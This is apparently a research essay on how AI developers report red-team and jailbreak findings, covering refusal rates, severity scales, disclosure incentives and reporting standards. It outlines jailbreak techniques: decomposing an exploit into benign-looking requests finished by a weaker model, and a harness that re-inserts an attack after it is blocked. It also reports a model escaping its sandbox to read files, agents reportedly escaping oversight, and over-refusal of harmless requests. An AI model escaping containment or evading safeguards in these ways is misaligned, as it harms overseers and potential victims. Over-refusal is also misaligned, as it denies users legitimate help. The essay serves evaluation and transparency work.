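| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

In the cybersecurity result that OpenAI announced, Astra had its lowest refusal rate and its smallest improvement over Sol, so OpenAI did not choose the most flattering result.

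The older models' scores depend heavily on how OpenAI built the set. Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks but got a safety score of 0.943 on the card's other set of severe biology prompts. The attackers were not targeting Astra, so the gap between Sol and Astra probably overstates how much safer Astra would be against attacks tailored to it.

OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. Half the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which tests whether Astra learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks. But the card gives only one combined rate. Astra could have refused 91.5% of the prompts from each source, or 99% from the familiar attacker and 84% from the unfamiliar one, which would be much less reassuring. OpenAI also doesn't identify the judge, give its error rate, or state how many tries each prompt got. If each try has an independent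 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about eight tries.

A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 87.5% on the cybersecurity set, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol scored 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse too much. SecureBio's test of Astra's biological safeguards measured responses to both harmful and harmless requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused more of the requests it should refuse than GPT-5.6 Sol did (82.9% compared with 66.2%), but it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones (95.3% compared with 99%).

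The 91.5% also excludes the effect of the production safeguards, which should stop many of the remaining attacks. OpenAI mostly describes jailbreaks against the complete system in words, without numbers. Its own searches found "additional jailbreaks" that elicited help with developing exploits, and it then took steps to block them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how many attempts the four companies made.

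## How serious the findings were

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to break each of two models and succeed ten times with each. With the first model, all ten successes are trivial, such as getting it to write an insult. With the second, eight are trivial and two give usable help with a weapon. Both developers can truthfully report a success rate of 1%, and a reader who has only that rate can't tell which model is dangerous.

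An average severity doesn't solve the problem. The table adds a third invented test and lists a grade for each success, from 1 (trivial) to 4 (usable help with a weapon).

| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Average level | Total if each level is five times as serious as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 258 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 34 |

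The second and third tests have the same average, although only the second produced help with a weapon. The last column distinguishes them, but its factor of five is arbitrary. If the developer publishes the count at each level, readers can choose their own weights.

### What a severity scale has to combine

The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how harmful, complete and accurate the model's answer is, how many harmful tasks the same method unlocks, and how much skill an attacker needs. A scale that grades only the answer leaves out the last two.

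*Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scores answers on a severity scale. An answer with moderately harmful information gets a 3, one with actionable harmful content that may lack technical detail gets a 4, and an extremely harmful one gets a 5. The scale mixes harm with completeness, so a complete guide to a minor crime and a vague guide to a serious one could both get a 4. It also gives an attack that worked once the same score as one that works on any request.

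Anthropic published an early draft of a broader scale in 2026, for cybersecurity only. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
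- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same output would score zero. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means a jailbreak's grade can fall because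 attackers' other tools have improved. Measuring uplift against other companies' models has the same drawback.

The discoverability axis could make a developer's own red-team findings look less serious. Anthropic gives a 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Contracted testers normally keep their methods confidential, even those an outsider could find in a day. IT Brief, a technology news site, describes another score on this axis for techniques that standard red-team effort can find. A confidential but easy-to-find jailbreak seems to fit both descriptions, so the grader has to choose between the two scores.

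Adding up scores can also hide a narrow but catastrophic finding. Anthropic therefore lets graders raise the level set by the total but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

### Severity scores in computer security

Graded findings are routine in computer security. Public databases score known software flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 or more is critical and the Log4Shell flaw has a 10. Researchers also have established procedures for reporting a flaw to the company responsible and agreeing when to publish it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams lack these practices and should adopt them. It cites a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red teaming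 reported a stage of vulnerability analysis, a standard part of a security engagement.

CVSS scores don't transfer well to jailbreaks. CVSS measures damage to the flawed system, such as stolen data or a service that stops working. After a jailbreak, the AI service still works, and the victim is somebody else. The CVSS base score also stays the same over time, as Log4Shell's 10 has, whereas a jailbreak becomes more serious when it works on a more capable model.

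Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class and each specific attack on it as a separate vulnerability. The choice of what to treat as a vulnerability affects the number of findings as well as their severity grades, because ten prompts that exploit one weakness could count as ten findings or one.

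*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied an older security scale, DREAD, to eight jailbreak methods. DREAD averages scores out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The methods scored between 5.8 and 7.8, with four rated "medium" and four "high". Their damage scores ranged only from 6 to 8. A jailbreak's damage depends on what the attacker asks for, so a score for the method alone can't distinguish the insults from the weapon in the invented tests.

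### No "critical-severity" jailbreak

In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which it says would be easy to discover, easy to weaponise, and universal on a model that gives high uplift. Anthropic made the same statement about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so the statement would still be true if Anthropic had found a dozen jailbreaks at CJS-3, "high". The scale covers only cybersecurity, and both cards' summaries make the statement in their paragraph on cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to biological weapons.

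The body of the Fable 5.1 card gives much more detail. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They reported 11 "candidate breaks" but found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, 74 hours without one is still compatible with an average of one every 25 hours.

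Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and explained why it took these less seriously. In one, Fable 5.1 had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the goal. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. The other four did, with help from a less capable model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which exploited the Log4Shell vulnerability, Fable 5.1 wrote some components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

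Anthropic stresses that these approaches took a lot of manual work and that the second model supplied the critical steps. It expects that less capable models could get comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little and a low grade would be right. But this is an expectation, which Anthropic could test by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone. An attacker who gets an exploit they couldn't otherwise have built doesn't care whether each request was within the policy.

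The choice of tasks also makes the results harder to grade. An exploit for a well-known flaw gives attackers little they don't already have, so it would score low on capability gain. The same splitting technique might be more serious against an unpublished flaw. Anthropic does not assign a CJS level to any of the 11 candidate breaks, so readers can't see how it would apply its own scale to such a case.

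Other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios that each contained a known flaw. It got useful information for only two of 200 chat queries, both of them dual-use, meaning they had legitimate as well as harmful uses. Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, with up to 400 calls to the model per task and goals such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. Together, these tests are decent evidence that serious cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 are hard to find, but someone who read only the one-sentence summary would have to take that on trust.

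### From 47 findings to ten

OpenAI doesn't say who narrowed the 47 findings from GPT-5's prompt-injection tests to the 10 "notable" ones. The testers may have chosen them, or OpenAI may have done so itself.

Without a rule for "notable", readers can't tell what the other 37 were. They might have been duplicates, attacks that worked once and never again, behaviour that OpenAI considers acceptable, or real but minor flaws. Readers lose nothing if duplicates are left out, but if there were 37 separate minor flaws, an attacker might be able to combine several into a serious attack, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a grade.

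OpenAI left some work on "other identified risks" for later. Those risks could include some of the ten notable issues or only less important ones, so anywhere from none to most of the ten could still have been open at launch.

In the biological campaign, OpenAI made a larger reduction, from 46 reported jailbreaks to three, but it stated the criterion, so readers can understand the reduction. Anthropic's review of the 11 candidate breaks is even easier to assess because readers can see the reasons and disagree with them.

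### Who grades the findings

A developer that grades its own findings has a reason to grade them low, because a serious finding can delay a release or take a product off the market. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and got information useful for cyberattacks. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely.

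Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and CNAS reported that its severity was still contested. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it has found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 either, so it evidently doesn't rate this one critical. That could be correct on a scale that considers how broadly a jailbreak works. But the US government considered the jailbreak serious enough to impose an export control it had never before used on an AI model, so a finding below "critical" can still matter a great deal.

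Developers can also use severity to soften a bad result. The fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the rules but were "low severity". They may have been right, but OpenAI doesn't give a severity scale or say how many outputs they read. It also doesn't report a similar review for the categories in which the fast version improved, where the remaining failures might have been severe.

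Testers can have an incentive to overstate how serious a finding is, as when a bounty program pays more for severe ones. A developer's decision to downgrade a finding therefore isn't proof of bias.

Graders with no stake in the result also disagree, as Anthropic's three chemists did about Mythos 5.1. The rule for combining their opinions can decide the outcome. Suppose three graders review a borderline jailbreak, and each independently has a 50% chance of calling it critical. The chance of a critical grade is 12.5% if the developer requires all three to agree, and 87.5% if one vote is enough. A developer that requires unanimity could therefore report "no critical findings" when it would probably have reported one if a single vote were enough.

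Written definitions reduce this kind of disagreement. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured how well its classifiers detect "Level 3" misbehaviour by the model, but Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that the card did not define the level. OpenAI defined it five months later in the Astra card.

Descriptions are useful for minor findings too. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but published a description of it, so readers who think escaping a sandbox is never minor can dispute the rating.

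## Why developers publish summaries without figures

Developers rarely explain why they leave the number of testers or the success rate out of a system card. The available explanations come from developers' general statements about red teaming, interviews with people who test models, and reasoning about what a company in that position would want. An explanation also has to account for the specific figure that is missing. For example, a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak may not justify withholding the number of people who looked for one.

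### Information hazards

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone do harm. Developers have given this as a reason for withholding details. Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice, warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. Their warning supports leaving out details, such as a working jailbreak prompt, that meet three conditions: attackers could use them, attackers are likely to read the report, and the harm would outweigh the benefit to other readers.

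The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives more detailed guidance in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It sorts information from biological tests into what developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The table lists its recommendations alongside what an attacker could learn from each item.

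| Information | What an attacker could learn | Forum's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How to exploit a specific model | How to repeat the attack | Private, at least until the developer fixes it or a set time passes |
| Detailed results and their interpretation | Which approaches came closest to working | Trusted experts only |
| Main findings, including participants' performance | Roughly how capable the model is | Public, unless the result itself is dangerous |
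| Hours spent on making the model perform better in the test | Very little | Possibly public |
| Participants' expertise and experience with the model | Very little | Public |

Success rates for separate topics are moderately useful to an attacker. If a developer reports that jailbreaks worked on 2% of requests about nerve agents and 30% of requests about dangerous viruses, an attacker learns which subject to start with, but not which method to use. The narrower the topic, the more the rate helps. OpenAI evidently accepts the risk for broad topics, since it published separate refusal rates for biology, violence and cybersecurity in the GPT-6 Astra card.

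The argument is very weak for effort figures, since an attacker gains practically nothing from learning that 19 biologists spent about 380 hours on GPT-5. The time it took to find a jailbreak is a partial exception, because reading "six hours" might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up, but OpenAI published that figure for GPT-5.5. The Forum also wants public reports to acknowledge limitations such as low statistical power, which readers can't assess without knowing how many people took part.

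The Forum notes that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because such a result gives attackers less to misuse. "No meaningful uplift" is one such claim. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

If developers publish full figures for harmless results and withhold them for dangerous ones, attackers can tell from the missing figures where the danger is, a problem the Forum doesn't discuss. A developer can avoid this by withholding the same figures whatever it finds. That is probably the best hazard-based reason for leaving success rates out of a reassuring report, but it is an inference, not a policy developers have announced. It also doesn't justify withholding the number of testers, which is the same whatever they find.

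### The exploratory nature of red teaming

Ahmad and colleagues also give grounds for a different defence of reporting findings in words. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. Outside testers are particularly useful where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody knows the system well enough to know what an ideal one would measure. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, discovered that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. OpenAI then used their data to develop safeguards and an automated test for the problem.

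A success rate would have added little to that discovery. Exploratory attempts are not a sample from any wider population, so a description in words may be less misleading than a percentage, which suggests precision that the work lacks.

Ahmad and colleagues describe the work in this way but don't give it as a reason for omitting figures, so that connection is an inference. Their list of what a developer might disclose supports it slightly. The list includes which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions, but not the number of testers, their hours or their success rates. It is only a list of possibilities, but it suggests that in late 2024 OpenAI didn't regard these figures as a standard part of a report.

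The argument is sound for success rates but much weaker for the other figures. A developer can state how many people explored a model and for how long without implying that they took a random sample. These figures matter more when the search is open-ended, because readers have no fixed set of tasks by which to judge how thorough it was. Severity ratings are also available in many cases, since OpenAI asks its testers to record a level of risk for each finding.

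The defence is also stronger when testers report a problem than when they report finding none. Once they have shown that a model can imitate a user's voice, the finding is valid whether it took them ten minutes or a month. If they report that they found nothing of concern, readers have no example to examine and instead need figures showing how much effort went into the search.

Finally, Ahmad and colleagues point out that models change after testing, so a finding may no longer apply to the product people use. People could keep citing a percentage long after it had become wrong. But a sentence such as "no meaningful uplift" can also become outdated, and a developer can put a date and a model version next to either.

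### Deadlines and habits

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) attributes some errors in model reports to rushed work. Developers typically write these reports on "aggressive commercial schedules", and the many teams that test the models, inside and outside the company, work under intense time pressure. Among outside testers, Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Deloitte's specialists had three days with Claude Opus 4.

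Interviews offer some support for this explanation. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed 10 experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Three described a conflict between the time testing needs and companies' pressure to release quickly. One, who develops evaluations and writes reports on them, said that many reports lack details about the evaluators because the writers are short of time or believe that technical details are enough to show the work's quality. The same person said that resources, including time, are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation.

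These reasons are believable and fairly innocent, but ten interviews can't show how common they are. One person made the remark about technical details, and it was about omitting how evaluators were chosen and trained, not about omitting success rates.

Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for a missing success rate from a manual exercise but a poor one for a missing number of testers, because the two figures take different amounts of work to produce. A developer almost always knows how many testers it hired. The hours they worked can be harder to establish, and Anthropic could only estimate them for its 2025 bounty programme. Success rates can take the most work, because someone has to decide which conversations count as attempts and which of those succeeded.

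They also don't explain why a figure is still missing months after release. OpenAI amended the Astra card several times in the month it came out, so a developer can add one later.

Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough documentation takes effort from evaluators who are often already short of resources. An outside team with only three days loses testing time if it spends an afternoon on paperwork. This objection has little force for a developer that only has to add a line to a 200-page card.

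Developers may also omit these figures because few people have asked for them. Only 7 of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined specified the evaluators' resources, such as model access, computing power and time. The researchers also checked 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two required or recommended reporting this information, and none of the six company policies did. A report writer who followed the usual guidance in early 2025 could have left out the evaluators' hours without breaking any rule or trying to hide anything.

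### Contracts and government partners

Outside testers usually work under contracts that may limit what either side can publish. A testing company may not want rivals to know how many people it assigns to a job. A government body may refuse to reveal how many specialists it has or what they know about weapons. If a developer has promised not to publish these details, it has to leave them out of its model report, even if readers would find them useful.

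There is little evidence for this explanation. Staufer and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, but as an obstacle to independent review of evaluations. They also note that OpenAI, in one of its 2024 system cards, acknowledged limits connected with classified information and restricted data. Ahmad and colleagues list intellectual property as one consideration when a developer chooses between internal and external testers. None of this shows that a contract has kept a headcount or a success rate out of a particular system card.

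Contracts with outside testers don't always prevent disclosure. OpenAI has published the hours worked by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic has done the same for Trajectory Labs. Such contracts also can't explain why OpenAI didn't say how many of its own experts attacked a browser with Astra.

Privacy justifies withholding testers' names more than it justifies withholding figures. Testers who work on weapons may not want to be identified, but Staufer and colleagues point out that a report can describe its evaluators anonymously and in aggregate. A description such as "five biologists with doctorates" doesn't identify anyone unless the field is tiny.

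The developer also helps decide what the contract allows. Two of the experts in *Audit Cards* said that outside evaluators depend on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to proprietary models, so an evaluator can't easily insist on publishing its figures. A confidentiality clause may therefore reflect the developer's preference, in which case the developer's incentives, rather than the contract, explain why the figures are missing.

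### Commercial incentives

A developer that publishes an attack success rate invites comparison with its rivals, which may be unfair because rates from different tests aren't comparable. Suppose two developers have equally safe models. One reports that 4% of attacks succeeded, and the other writes that attacks "rarely" succeeded. A journalist can use the 4% in a headline much more easily than the word "rarely".

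Publishing figures also makes it easier for critics to be specific. Anthropic published the thresholds of its Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, so outsiders could attack them in detail. Google DeepMind published much less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the criticism it received was vaguer and probably less embarrassing.

The wish to avoid bad publicity could explain a wider range of missing figures than any other reason. A low number of testing hours makes a test look careless, a high attack success rate makes a model look unsafe, and a severe finding makes a release look reckless. This explanation is mostly inferred, because a company is unlikely to announce that it left out a number to protect its image. Since it fits every omission, it is easy to apply without evidence, so accounts from people inside the companies are worth examining.

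For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 red teamers in China, from technology companies, universities and government projects, after two pilot interviews. They found that red teaming often began only after the product was built, and sometimes just before release, when a serious problem would be expensive to fix.

One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another had helped break into a weather-prediction system and pause its sensors. Leaders at first thought some of the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for publicity, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, so that regulators would pay attention to someone else.

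These accounts show that some managers would prefer not to have bad findings, and such managers would be unlikely to welcome a public count of them. But Ren and colleagues didn't study system cards, and most of their interviewees worked on products or research quite unlike the release of a frontier model. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The paper does mention that reputational risk gives companies strong incentives not to disclose red-team results, but it takes this point from earlier work. The interviews therefore support the commercial explanation of vague system cards only indirectly.

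Published figures also have a limit. If a manager stops an exercise early, for example on the fifth day, the count of successful attacks will be accurate but misleadingly low. Readers would need both the planned and actual length of the test to notice.

Some evidence also counts against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI published the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and its announcement of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks used the category with the lowest refusal rate. OpenAI would have left out both if it published only flattering numbers.

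### California's rule on misleading statements

A number is easier to prove false than a vague description. If a developer reports that 1% of attacks succeeded and its logs record 3%, the report is clearly wrong, but almost any count would be consistent with a statement that attacks "may occasionally succeed". A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the vague wording, particularly where the law punishes false statements about safety.

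California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A claim of "no meaningful uplift" could easily fall under this rule. The law also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

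The law's redaction rules might also encourage vagueness. Large developers must publish "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, but the law doesn't specify any figures these must include. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it never writes the success rate into the card, it arguably hasn't redacted anything and has nothing to justify. This seems inconsistent with the law's preamble, in which the legislature calls for "standardized, and objective reporting".

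However, the threat to an honest developer is small. The ban doesn't apply to good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances, so a careful estimate that later proves wrong should be exempt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added this exemption by amendment and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The rule covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so vague wording isn't safe either. Suppose two of five experts think a model gives serious help with a weapon, and the developer writes that "experts found no meaningful uplift". That contains no false number, but a court could well find it misleading. "Three of five experts found no meaningful uplift" would have been safer.

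No developer or lawyer appears to have said publicly that SB 53 leads to vaguer system cards. Law firms' guides, such as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) and one by ZwillGen, describe the ban for companies that must comply with it. The closest thing to the argument is an exchange in the comments on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One commenter argued that the risk of penalties gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the same law forces them to publish summaries, so they can't stay silent. The first answered that the incentive still applies to interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Neither discussed publishing the required summary without numbers, which the law seems to allow.

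SB 53 may have strengthened the habit of publishing summaries without figures, but it didn't start it. California enacted the law in September 2025. Meta had already reported "no significant uplift" from Llama 3 in 2024, and in August 2025 OpenAI had published Microsoft's qualitative account of a million conversations with GPT-5.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". Although the dispute was about a company policy and not a red-team result, the ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence that a precise rule might not have.

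In a larger case, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested such agents under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. If the state's account is right, the assurances were broad descriptions of how carefully OpenAI worked, so a company can be sued over general safety claims as well as specific figures.

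### When silence counts as bad news

If companies withhold figures for commercial reasons, readers could assume the worst. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods, this kind of suspicion can force almost all of them to disclose it. The argument applies equally well to developers that know their attack success rates.

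Suppose many developers have run the same test, with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 10%. Each can publish its rate or stay silent, but none can lie. If all of them stay silent, readers assume that each has the average rate, 5%. Any developer with a lower rate then gains by publishing it. Once they publish, the remaining developers have rates between 5% and 10%, so readers raise their assumption to 7.5%. Now every silent developer below 7.5% gains by publishing, which raises the assumption to 8.75%, and so on. In the end, only a developer at 10% has no reason to publish, and readers assume that any silent developer has that rate.

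System cards obviously don't work like this. The argument depends on several assumptions, and economists have studied what happens when they fail.

Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure. In his model the cost is the same whether the news is good or bad. For red-team figures, it might be the time to compile them, a legal review, or the trouble of answering critics of the method. Suppose publishing does as much damage to a developer's reputation as adding two percentage points to its success rate. A developer with a rate of 5% is then treated as if it had 7%, and one with 7% as if it had 9%. If c is the cost and t is the rate at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence, then:

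t + c = (t + 10)/2, so t = 10 − 2c

The right-hand side of the first equation is the average rate of the silent developers, whose rates range from t to 10%. With a cost of two points, t is 6%. Developers with rates below 6% publish, the rest stay silent, and readers assume a silent developer has a rate of 8%. If the cost rises to five points, nobody publishes.

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that outsiders know whether a company has the information. Suppose disclosure is free again, but 25 out of 100 developers never worked out a success rate and can't prove that they didn't. A silent developer may now have a bad result or no result. Of the 75 developers with a figure, the 50 with rates below 6.7% publish and the 25 with higher rates stay silent.

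Readers can't tell the 50 silent developers apart. Half haven't measured their rate, and their true rates average 5%. The other half have bad rates, which average 8.3%. Readers therefore assume 6.7% for all of them, so a developer whose true rate is 9% benefits from staying silent. If a share q of developers has no figure, the cut-off above which the others stay silent in this example is 10/(1 + √q) per cent. The cut-off falls as q rises, so bad rates are easier to hide when more developers don't count.

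Dye's model fits human red teaming well. Because the work is often exploratory, a developer may have no success rate to report, and readers can't distinguish it from a developer that left out a rate it disliked. The lack of a rate is a less convincing explanation for large automated exercises. Microsoft very probably used a program to sort its million conversations with GPT-5, so readers have more reason to think it chose not to publish a rate.

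Neither model explains well why developers often leave out the number of testers. A developer knows how many people it hired, readers know that it knows, and publishing the number has almost no downside. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, readers should assume that an unstated team was very small, so any developer with a decent-sized team should be quick to publish the number.

The most likely reason is that many readers don't treat a missing figure as bad news. Two of the experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Someone who reads a card like this may never notice that it omits the number of testers. In the example with free disclosure and a figure for every developer, suppose half the readers ignore the omission and assume the overall average of 5%. If developers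 care about their average reputation among all readers, those with rates above 6.7% will withhold their figures, even though the other half of the readers correctly assume that developers who do so average 8.3%. If no reader notices the omission, every developer with a worse-than-average result can withhold it without hurting its reputation.

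## Proposed minimum figures for red-team reports

Readers would notice a missing figure more easily if they had a list of the figures to expect. Academics, an industry body, government institutes and OpenAI have all published lists of what an evaluation report should contain. None of these lists sets a fixed minimum for every red-team report, but they overlap enough to suggest one.

### Which proposals cover red teaming

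Feffer and colleagues found that developers had no standard way to disclose the details of a red-teaming exercise, so they wrote a bank of questions specifically for red teaming, covering everything from planning to the final report. The Audit Cards template, which Staufer and colleagues based on 25 earlier papers, applies to any kind of evaluation, including red teaming. Developers can add the information to a system card instead of writing a separate document. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers also include red teaming, but only in biology.

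OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), written for outside evaluators, divides their claims into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. Red teaming can support any of these, and the evidence a report needs depends on which kind of claim the evaluator is making.

Version 1 of STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, all written for chemical and biological benchmarks rather than red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of these to matter for red teaming too, but warn that meeting them would not be sufficient and that some would need adapting. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent system cards against it.

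The government institutes that test AI models have also left red teaming for later. Their joint body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, which gives guidance on automated evaluations, the kind of test that system cards already report best. *Best Practice* excludes red teaming, even when it is automated, along with human uplift studies and expert assessments.

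Red teamers themselves want more consistent reports. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a CSET study presented at DEF CON in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should cover the threat model (who might attack and what harm they could do), the method in detail, the harms that testers elicited, and information that helps fix the problems. None of these items requires a figure, so a developer could describe its method at length and still leave out how many people used it.

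### Testers, time and money

Feffer and colleagues ask for the most information about effort. They ask how many team members came from inside and outside the company, what expertise and incentives those members had, and why the developer chose them. They also ask whether the exercise had a time limit, and how much time, computing power, money and access to experts it used. In the cases they reviewed, developers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for experts. This omission is unhelpful because claims about weapons depend mostly on the experts.

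Audit Cards recommends disclosing evaluators' expertise and background, and the time, computing power and funding they had. It also recommends disclosing how the developer selected and paid them, and whether a non-disclosure agreement limited what they could report. It doesn't explicitly call for the number of evaluators. Neither does the Frontier Model Forum, although it wants public reports to describe participants' expertise.

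For full credit on one of STREAM's safeguard criteria, a report has to describe how rigorously the developer tried to get past the safeguards, for example by giving the time red teamers spent. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, an internal red team developed 47 jailbreak techniques, 39 ways around content filters and three ways to recover knowledge the model had been trained to forget. The work took 240 person-hours over six weeks, equivalent to one person working full time. A reader would not guess that from "our internal red team worked on this for six weeks".

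OpenAI asks evaluators to report the "budget" of a test, meaning the turns of conversation, tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), attempts, elapsed time and cost. It doesn't ask for the number of testers or their qualifications. These figures suit automated attacks, where the budget can greatly change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

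The same reasoning applies to human testers. If they were still finding new jailbreaks on their last day, their total is a lower bound on what they would have found in a longer exercise. A developer could show this by reporting the number of new findings per day, but none of the proposals includes this figure.

OpenAI gives this advice to others but has not always followed it. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, published three months later, OpenAI did not report the hours spent on Irregular's outside tests.

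### What testers attacked and what counted as success

Under most of the proposals, reports would identify the model version and the safeguards that were active. OpenAI adds the "harness", meaning the tools and software through which the model works. The UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows why the harness matters. Its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a reusable attack into each interaction and kept it in place after the safeguards blocked a request. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window might have needed much longer.

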